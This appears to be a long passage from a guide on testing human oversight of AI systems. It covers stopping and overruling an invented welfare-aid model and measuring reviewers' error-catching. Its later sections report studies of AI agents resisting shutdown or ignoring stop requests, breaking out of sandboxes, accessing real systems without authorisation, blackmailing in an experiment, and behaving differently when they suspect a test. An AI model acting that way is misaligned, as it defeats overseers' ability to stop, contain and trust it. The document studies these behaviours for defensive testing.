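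Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result can exaggerate its accuracy. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that would each be right about 90 per cent of new aid applications. The developers test each on 1,000 files, where chance alone typically moves a result by about 1 percentage point either way. If the 20 results varied independently, the best would score about 91.8 per cent on average, although that checkpoint is no better than the rest. In practice, checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is smaller. Developers can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint with one set of files and reporting its accuracy on another set that nobody has used for choosing.

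The tester also needs to know the control requirements. In a hypothetical comparison, checkpoint A is right in 92 per cent of all cases but only 70 per cent of those with irregular earnings, while checkpoint B is right in 91 per cent of all cases and 85 per cent of those with irregular earnings. An engineer whose job is to improve accuracy would choose A, but the city should choose B because it set out to protect people with irregular earnings. It should also keep A's results on file so that it can later explain why it accepted slightly lower overall accuracy.

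Comparing stages of training can also show where a behaviour comes from. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of the safety-related properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Later stages such as reinforcement learning contributed less than the team had expected. The team warns against applying this finding to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. Developers who can trace a fault to a particular stage know how far back in training they have to go to remove it.

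### Stopping and going back

Large training runs break down often enough that engineers have routines for it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists nine earlier papers on instabilities in training large models. One of them, *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), describes a Google run with about 20 sudden jumps in the loss. Each time, the engineers returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers used them with a different checkpoint, so the data were not obviously bad. Another of the nine, Meta's *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. Meta published the engineers' logbook, which is a useful model for deciding what to record during a run.

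Engineers can see a jump in the loss within minutes, but a learned behaviour such as reward hacking may go unnoticed for days, which affects how long the team must keep its checkpoints. Suppose engineers save a checkpoint every four hours and delete those older than a week. The model starts reward hacking on day 12, and somebody notices on day 20. The oldest remaining checkpoint, from day 13, already has the behaviour, so the team has to start from the beginning. Keeping one checkpoint from each day of the run would have used some extra storage but saved 11 days of training.

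If the team goes back to day 11 and resumes with the same tasks and reward, the model will probably learn the same trick again, so the record of a restart should state what has changed. It should also list everything the team restored, because a model checkpoint may not work properly with a newer reward model or a different position in the data.

More people should have the authority to halt a training run than to resume it, because an unnecessary halt wastes a few hours of computing, while an unjustified restart may let a fault reach the finished model. Any engineer on duty should be able to halt a run without asking permission, and managers should not treat a false alarm as a failure. Resuming should require approval from a second person who is not responsible for the schedule. The team should also test the halt early in the run, when little is at stake, and confirm that it can restore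 a checkpoint, since a saved file that has never been loaded may be unusable.

### Systems that keep learning in use

Some systems keep training after release. The developers could let the aid model learn every night from the day's decisions, which would keep it up to date when the council changes a rule. ISO/IEC treats such continuous learning systems separately in its requirements for controllability. They need separate treatment because they soon differ from the version that people tested and approved.

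Training on reviewers' decisions also creates a feedback loop. Suppose the model wrongly proposes refusing 100 eligible applicants, and reviewers correct 30 of these proposals. The other 70 refusals enter the training data as correct answers, and the next version makes the same mistake more confidently. Reviewers may then correct even fewer. Agreement between the model and reviewers would rise, and the city might mistake this for an improvement in the model. To break the loop, the city can have officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's proposals, and measure the model only against these decisions.

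Outsiders can exploit continuous learning too. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to repeat racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft could shut Tay down, but it had no step for a person to review what Tay had learned before Tay used it.

The simplest such point is a delay, in which the model in use stays fixed while a copy learns, and the copy replaces it only after passing a comparison. The comparison needs a fixed set of files to show whether the copy has forgotten anything, and a recent set to show whether it has kept up with new rules. Pfau and Jung recommend computing the validation error continuously on recent data for the same reason. The city might let small updates through automatically but require a person's approval whenever the copy's proposals differ from the current model's on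 more than, say, 2 per cent of the fixed files. It should add up these changes over time, since 20 updates of 1 per cent each can produce a very different model without triggering a review.

Replacing the model should be what ISO/IEC calls an atomic operation, which the system is guaranteed to perform either in full or not at all. Otherwise, a fault halfway through an update could leave two reviewers with proposals from different versions. Returning to the previous version should work the same way. Going back does not correct decisions that people have already made with the faulty version, so the record of each decision has to include the version number of the model that proposed it. If the city discovers on Friday that Tuesday's update was bad, it can then reopen the affected files among the 640 applications from those four days.

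Some AI agents change without any training because they save notes about past tasks and read them before the next one. A mistaken note, such as "applicants with two jobs never qualify", can alter every later proposal even though the model's parameters stay the same. Developers should therefore give these notes version numbers, let people read and delete them, and include them when restoring a system to an earlier state.

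## Testing whether the system can be stopped and overruled

A control can appear in every design document and still fail in the finished system. The suspend switch may stop the wrong server, or a reviewer's override may change what the screen shows but not the payment. So before release, the team has to turn each control requirement into a test that the system could fail. No ready-made score can replace these tests. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found well-developed criteria for fairness but little comparable for the other European principles, which include human agency and oversight.

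ISO/IEC TS 8200 divides this testing into verification and validation. Verification consists of functional tests to establish whether a control works and non-functional tests to measure its speed, behaviour under load and side effects. Validation then examines the control in realistic use.

### The test record

"The head of the aid office can suspend the model" is too vague to test, because it leaves open how quickly the model must stop and what should happen to the application it is working on. A test record makes the requirement precise (this record and all the other details of the city's tests are invented):

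| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Model running; of the day's 160 applications, 37 decided, 122 waiting and 1 in progress |
| Trigger | Head of the aid office presses "suspend" |
| Expected state | No new proposals; all 160 applications either decided or waiting; reviewers can open every file |
| Time limit | 10 seconds |
| Result | Fail: proposals stopped after 4 seconds, but only 159 applications remain |

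The tester should fill in every row but the last before running the test, so nobody can relax the limits after seeing the result. In this case the model did stop, so a tester who watched only the screen would have recorded a pass. After the developers fix the fault, the tester should repeat the other tests too, since a change to the queue can break the override.

### Does each control work?

The override test has to follow the decision through to the applicant. The tester creates a fictitious applicant for whom the model recommends refusal, and a reviewer changes the decision to a grant of €300 a month. The tester then checks that the payment file contains €300 for this person, that the letter states the same amount, and that the log holds both the model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision. The tester checks again the next morning, in case a nightly program has restored the refusal.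 A second test should change a grant to a refusal, because the software may handle the two changes separately.

The payment and the letter should change together. ISO/IEC uses the computing term "transaction" for a set of related operations with four properties, each of which suggests a test:

| Property | What it means for an override | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | The payment and the letter both change, or neither does | Cut the connection between the two changes |
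| Consistency | The payment and the letter agree | Compare the names and amounts |
| Isolation | Simultaneous decisions do not get mixed up | Have two reviewers decide the same file at once |
| Durability | A saved decision survives a crash | Restart the server straight after the decision |

To check that a stop leaves no application half-processed, the tester counts the decided and waiting applications. Every application must be in exactly one of these groups, and it counts as decided only if its payment and letter match the decision. The tester should also restart the model, because an application that was handled correctly during the stop may be processed twice afterwards.

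To test reversal, the tester withdraws a refusal that has already gone out and confirms that the housing office received the correction. To test a handover, the deputy tries to take the switch while the head of office still holds it, and then the head tries to release it before anyone has accepted it. The switch should always have exactly one holder. The tester should also cut the link between the model and the review screen to confirm that proposals stop. Finally, the tester should check that people without permission, such as the reviewers, cannot suspend the whole model.

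### Speed, load and side effects

A stop command may work but take effect too late. The tester should measure the time from the trigger until the system reaches the expected state, and report the slowest result as well as the average. Suppose the stop command waits in the same queue as incoming applications, which take half a second each to clear. The stop is almost immediate on a quiet afternoon but takes five minutes when 600 applications are in the queue the morning after a filing deadline.

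Suspending the model can have side effects worse than a delay. It might also switch off the log or lock reviewers out of the files they need to decide by hand. The stop may not last, either. Many servers run a program that restarts anything that has crashed, and it could restart the suspended model during the night. ISO/IEC describes a state as stable if the system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same, within a tolerance, for a specified period, so the tester should keep watching after the model stops.

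### How many successful stops are enough?

Suppose the testers stop the aid model 299 times, and it reaches the expected state within the time limit every time. By the zero-failure rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for conditions like those they tested. Pressing the switch 299 times on the same idle system is little better than pressing it once, because software in the same state usually does the same thing. If the testers divide the stops equally among five conditions, such as a full queue or a slow network, each condition gets about 60. That is only enough to show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate in that condition is below about 5 per cent.

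Random tests also tend to miss faults that depend on exact timing. Suppose a stop does damage only if it comes in the 0.05 seconds between the change to the payment and the change to the letter. With 160 decisions a day, these intervals add up to 8 seconds of an eight-hour day, so 299 stops at random times would have only about an 8 per cent chance of hitting one. A much better test is to pause the software between the two changes and press the switch then.

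A failure rate of 1 per cent may still be too high. If the city stops the model ten times a year, it would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one failed stop that year. The hold on outgoing mail is a backup. If each control fails 1 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both would fail together only once in 10,000 stops. But if both depend on the same network, one outage could disable them both, so the testers should try both with the network down.

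### Trying the controls in real use

The switch may meet a specification that wrongly assumes the head of office is always at work. Validation should therefore include an unannounced drill on an ordinary working day with the usual staff. The city could add a run of wrongful refusals for fictitious applicants, then time how long staff take to suspend the model, hold the letters and begin deciding by hand. It might discover that the deputy has no password, or that two of the four reviewers have never decided a file without a proposal. Since deciding by hand is slower, the city should bring in extra staff that day so that the drill does not delay real applications. It should test separately whether reviewers notice single wrong proposals in their daily work.

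Clause 9 of the specification also has a heading for retrospective validation, which in engineering generally means judging a system by the records of its past use. If reviewers overrode the aid model 1,100 times last year, an analyst can compare each decision with the payments the city made. If 11 grants never reached the payment file, the failure rate is 1 per cent, and the analyst can identify the 11 families the city owes money.

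### Asking a language model to stop

The aid model stops when the program around it ceases to send it applications, and the model has no influence over this. An agent based on a language model, however, may receive the order to stop as a message. Its response is learned behaviour that can vary with the wording, the task and what it has just read. Testers therefore have to examine both the engineered function that ends the agent's process and the agent's tendency to comply when someone asks it to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that even a firmly worded instruction to allow shutdown is only one of the factors that affect the model's response.

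In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Some did so despite explicit instructions not to. Surprisingly, models complied less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve themselves, because resistance vanished in their tests once the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. The models failed to stop in either case, but the cause affects which remedy to choose.

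A more recent test, from October 2026, found low rates of non-compliance overall, with large differences between models. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests at different points in recorded tasks and gave seven models a way to check whether each request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on a set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers. They also ran smaller tests without the check, including some in which the request was false and the right response was to continue. The results for the command-line tasks were:

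| Model | Did not comply, with a way to check the request | Did not comply, with no way to check | Stopped on a false request, with no way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
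| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to verify a stop request, those that were easiest for an operator to stop also tended to be the easiest for an outsider to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 96 per cent of genuine requests but also with 81 per cent of false ones. Developers should give agents a way to verify stop requests, and testers should include false requests as well as genuine ones.

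Agents sometimes failed to comply even after verifying a request. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models kept going to submit work that was nearly finished. Others hurried when warned that they had almost used up their budget, although the warning included an order to stop. In the tests without a check, this warning led to the most non-compliance, 31 per cent on the command-line tasks, compared with 3 per cent for a halt in the name of a human overseer. In 77 per cent of the failures without a check, the agent carried on working without refusing or asking for a delay. A tester therefore has to look at what the agent does after the request, because a search for refusals would miss most failures.

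A model can pass every test in the developer sessions and still fail often elsewhere. Four models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, had no failures in those sessions across 3,000 tests each. If the tests were independent, the zero-failure rule would put each model's failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But the tests reused 50 sessions and six wordings, and Fable 5 failed 23 per cent of the time on the command-line tasks when it could not check the request. The source of the signal may also matter. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes testing a halt signal that comes from the resource an agent is using. The agent has to notice this signal before it can comply.

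### Respect for limits on authority

Besides stopping when told to, an agent should stay within the limits its operator has set. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic tests whether models respect this limit by giving them routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

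Agents reach outside their sandbox more often than they misuse what they find there. Anthropic's O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. Testers should record both rates. The rate of misaligned behaviour is a better guide to immediate harm, but an operator cannot rely on a boundary that an agent crosses in a quarter of runs. The test scenarios put something useful just outside the sandbox, so both rates should be lower in ordinary work. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a tool for reporting security holes, reduced reaching outside by up to 96 per cent, which would cut a rate of 25 per cent to 1 per cent.

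Agents have also exceeded their authority outside staged scenarios. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The newest model stopped once it recognised that it was on the real internet, but an older one did not always stop. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took action against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this behaviour severe. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) puts the rate at 21 per cent of tests. Mythos 5 also did far worse than its successor in the weakened sandbox, which is some evidence that the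 sandbox scenarios measure a real tendency.

### Stopping an agent from outside

A stop enforced outside the model is stronger evidence of control than the model's obedience. An operator who ends an agent's process, withdraws its passwords or cuts its network connection does not need the agent to read or accept a command. Engineers can inspect these mechanisms, and most test results remain valid when developers replace the model. A compliance rate applies to one version of a model under certain conditions. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ more than twelvefold on the same sandbox measure.

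Outside controls can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's incidents, the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's own sandbox, but says models did exploit faulty settings. Testers should therefore check the barrier before they test the agent, for example by trying to reach a public website from inside the sandbox. They should also test the barrier against the most capable model available, because a newer model may escape a barrier that contained an earlier one. Anthropic now asks pre-release models to try to escape so it can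 fix the weaknesses they find.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI tightened limits on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests before resuming them. The first two changes work whether or not the model cooperates.

Obedience is still useful because a cooperative agent can save its work and leave files in order, whereas a sudden cut may leave them half-changed. A sensible arrangement is to ask the agent to stop, then cut its access automatically if it is still working 30 seconds later. Testers should try this on an agent that ignores the request, because an agent that obeys never triggers the cut. They should not estimate the chance of both steps failing by multiplying the two failure rates. The city could do that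 because its two switches were unrelated, but an agent that can resist the request may also be the most able to disable the cut.

### Models that suspect a test

A serious weakness of all tests of learned behaviour is that the model may recognise the test and act differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29 per cent of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, privately considered that it was being tested. These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish an increase. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports similar findings for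 two models from other companies, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The model formed these beliefs itself, so something else about the runs might explain part of the difference. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that avoided this problem by changing the prompt. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

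A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct objective raised their scores, and telling them a wrong one lowered them. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. A model can also do harm because it believes that nothing is real. When Anthropic reran its incidents in simulation, newer models did harm less often, and only after they had said that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about generalising from this result.

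A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the agent suspects that it is being tested. Suppose an agent obeys all of 1,000 stop requests but suspects a test in 960 of them. The zero-failure rule would put its failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 40 requests are evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent. Even this assumes that testers can identify the 40, and models do not always write down what they suspect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

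Testers have responded partly by making tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues found that tests based on developers' real conversations were significantly harder for outside judges to recognise as tests than those based on benchmark tasks. OpenAI paused internal use of a model after several incidents, then built tests from the failures it had observed and matched them to the length of real tasks. Improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is better evidence that the tests are useful than realism alone. OpenAI also predicts a new model's behaviour by running it on recent conversations with users. This makes the model's suspicion that it is being tested less of a problem, but OpenAI concedes that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data because the conversations are private.

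Testers can also change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested and measure the effect. They can state or withhold the purpose of a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and report both results. Developers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the signals associated with suspicion. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model misbehaved more and mentioned less often that it was being tested. Suppressing a signal may disturb other parts of the model, so the higher rate of misbehavior is not necessarily the true one, but a large rise is a good reason to distrust the original score.

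People cancel agents' tasks every day, so a developer can gather evidence without staging a test by recording whether each agent stopped, how long it took and whether a control outside the model had to stop it. The developer should start keeping these records during supervised, low-risk work, before giving the agent wider permissions. The records will include few emergencies, so the developer still needs to stage tests for those, with a control outside the model ready to stop the agent if it does not comply.

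## Testing whether human overseers catch errors

An override that passes every technical test protects applicants only if reviewers use it in the right cases. In the invented aid example, four reviewers with six hours each have 1,440 minutes a day for 160 applications, or 9 minutes per case. Suppose that 5 per cent of the model's proposals are wrong, which makes 8 a day. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of these, 3.2 remain. If they also overrule 5 per cent of the 152 correct proposals, they add 7.6 errors. The city then makes 10.8 wrong decisions a day, compared with 8 if it accepted every proposal unread.

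### Measuring an overseer

A test of an overseer therefore needs at least two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the wrongful overrule rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

catch rate × *p* > wrongful overrule rate × (1 − *p*)

For the city, 0.6 × 0.05 must exceed the wrongful overrule rate × 0.95, so reviewers must overrule fewer than about 3.2 per cent of correct proposals. This limit gets stricter as the model improves. If only 1 per cent of proposals were wrong, the limit for the same reviewers would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

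This count treats all errors as equally harmful. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful grant, as assumed earlier, and all 8 wrong proposals are refusals of eligible people, the harm without review is 8 × 9 = 72 units a day. If the reviewers' wrongful overrules all turn correct refusals into grants, review cuts the harm to 3.2 × 9 + 7.6 = 36.4 units, even though it adds errors. If their wrongful overrules all turn correct grants into refusals, review raises the harm to 10.8 × 9 = 97.2 units. The overall figures are the same in both cases, so the city needs separate rates for proposed refusals and proposed grants.

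Organisations often measure how often people agree with the system, because any log records this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's requests, this figure does not prove carelessness. Perfect reviewers of the aid model would also agree with 95 per cent of its proposals, because 95 per cent are right. Reviewers who overruled 8 files a day at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only one error every two or three days.

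Time is the third thing to measure. Without the model's proposals, the four reviewers can decide only 100 applications a day, spending 14.4 minutes on each, so 9 minutes is too short to decide every file afresh. If they spent 4 minutes on each file that looked simple, they could give about 77 files the full 14.4 minutes. This may be sensible, but an average of 9 minutes would not show it. The city should record the time spent on each file and compare the files where reviewers caught errors with those where they missed them. If reviewers typically spent 4 minutes on the files with missed errors, the problem is how they pick out the simple files.

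### Ability and readiness to object

A reviewer can reach a high catch rate by understanding the files or by objecting to nearly everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It turns the catch rate *H* and the wrongful overrule rate *F* into two other numbers:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

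*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and is 0 for someone who overrules both equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting, and a positive value means the reviewer is reluctant to object. The city's reviewers have a *d*′ of 1.90 and a *c* of 0.70.

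With these numbers, the city can estimate what would happen if it changed only one of them:

| Reviewers | Wrong proposals missed per day | Correct proposals overruled per day | Wrong decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| As measured | 3.2 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Same ability, slower to object | 5.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Greater ability (*d*′ = 3), same readiness to object | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |

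The third row is close to the best that reviewers of this ability can do if the city counts only errors. They would catch just 30 per cent of the wrong proposals, but the total number of errors falls because they leave correct proposals alone. Telling them to be more critical would increase that total. A large improvement would require greater ability, which may take better information, training or more time. These estimates are rough because they assume that the evidence for and against a proposal follows two bell curves of equal width.

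How readily a reviewer should object depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, gives the formula. If we count the benefit of a right decision as the harm it avoids, it becomes:

evidence needed = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a wrongful overrule ÷ harm of a missed error)

"Evidence" here means how many times likelier the facts in the file would be if the proposal were wrong than if it were right. When 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and both errors are equally bad, this ratio must exceed 95/5 = 19 to justify overruling a proposal. If missing a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as wrongly overruling a refusal, the threshold falls to about 2. Nobody can expect reviewers to work this out for each file, but managers who tell them to "use common sense" leave them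 to guess how the council weighs the two errors.

Separating ability from readiness also helps designers choose between interfaces. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people can be equally accurate with two AI tools even though one tool has changed how much evidence they demand. When a tool offered evidence about possible answers without recommending one, people's threshold stayed about the same as without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI models that oversee other models, and finds that a record of the steps behind a recommendation changes how readily the overseeing models object. If a new display lowered the reviewers' ability, the city would have to change what the display shows, but clearer instructions might be enough if it only changed their readiness to object.

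### Planting errors

To calculate a catch rate, the tester has to know which outputs are wrong, but in ordinary work the missed errors are hidden among the accepted proposals. The city's reviewers accept about 148 proposals a day, of which about 3 are wrong, so an expert would have to decide about 46 accepted files again to find a single miss. Planting known errors is much quicker, as it is when testing the monitors of a training run.

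Airport security has long done this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag at unpredictable moments during normal work. The screener must respond as if the threat were real. The software then reveals that the item was fictional, or that the screener missed it, and keeps a record. The EDPS recommends the technique as a model for overseeing automated decisions, partly to measure performance and partly because people who rarely see a fault stop looking for one.

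Spain's AESIA recommends a similar method, called a forced error mode, in which the system is made to produce some wrong outputs. In its example, an aid system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official must notice, mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range. AESIA wants providers to make this mode available only in test environments, since planting errors in live use could cause real errors. Deployers would use it before release and for training.

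The restriction protects applicants but weakens the test, because people check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Airports can insert fictional threats into live screening because these harm nobody. The city could do something similar by adding fictitious applicants to the live queue, with a block that stops their files from reaching the payment system or the housing office. This goes beyond AESIA's advice, so the city should first prove that the block works.

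A test should also plant errors sparingly. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The formula for evidence suggests that this is because a reviewer needs far less evidence to justify an objection when half of all outputs are wrong. A training session in which half the proposals are wrong will therefore overstate how many errors the same people catch in their normal work. Planting two files a day would raise the share of wrong proposals only from 5 to about 6 per cent. It would take 18 minutes of the reviewers' time a day and produce 100 results in 50 working days.

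Even 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60 of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 per cent. With 25 planted errors per reviewer, each person's margin is about 19 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the four reviewers. The formula for *d*′ can also fail in very small tests, because someone who catches all 10 planted errors has a rate of 100 per cent, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors, giving 10.5/11, or about 95 per cent.

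Measuring wrongful overrules needs a different method. Suppose testers gave reviewers 100 correct proposals and they overruled 5. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent, so the city would not know whether it was above the break-even point of 3.2 per cent. But reviewers overrule only about 12 proposals a day, so an expert could decide all of those again. Over seven working days, the expert would go through about 87 files and find roughly 53 wrongful overrules, out of some 1,060 correct proposals in that time. That puts the rate between about 3.7 and 6.3 per cent, which is too high if the city counts only errors.

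Which errors testers plant matters as much as how many. Reviewers who catch an income typed with an extra zero may still accept the wrongful refusal of someone with irregular earnings, especially if the office has always made that mistake. The benefits lawyer should write the test files, using errors from successful appeals as well as invented ones. Testers should count requests for a second opinion separately, since they are neither catches nor misses. Managers should not punish misses alone, because reviewers can avoid misses by overruling everything.

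### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. DIN's contents list for the draft standard prEN 18229-3 has a heading called "Testing for automation bias" and a separate one on awareness of it, which suggests that telling overseers about the bias will not be enough.

A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, because the missed errors may be hard to see. The tester needs to compare the reviewers with people who decide the same files without the model. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 15 per cent of a set of eligible applicants when they work alone, and 40 per cent when the model proposes refusal. The model's influence then accounts for the additional 25 percentage points. Randomly assigning files to the two conditions helps prevent one group from getting easier files.

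Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce accuracy, even among experienced specialists. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists were about 80 per cent accurate when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

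Explanations do not reliably prevent this. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, which can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The city would therefore need to test the review screen with explanations of wrong proposals, because explanations of correct ones will always look helpful.

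### When the recommendations discriminate

Medical tests have a fairly clear right answer, but overseers of hiring or lending systems also have to notice unfairness, which may be invisible in any single case. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment on this problem by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game that tested whether they would repay money, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

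About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

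Participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians. The fair model did not remove nationality bias, since participants still acted partly on their own preferences.

Yet they did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic model marked women down, and even weak influence can produce discrimination if it always pushes in the same direction. An audit that measured only how often people followed the advice would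 have suggested that the professionals judged independently and missed the effect on women and Italians.

The experiment is limited as evidence about oversight because the stakes were only a few euros. It also doesn't measure how often overseers catch errors, since participants had to choose one of two strangers instead of deciding whether a recommendation was wrong. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override recommendations, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

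A more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington also found that people mirrored an AI system's bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. The test is inexpensive, but most of the bias remained.

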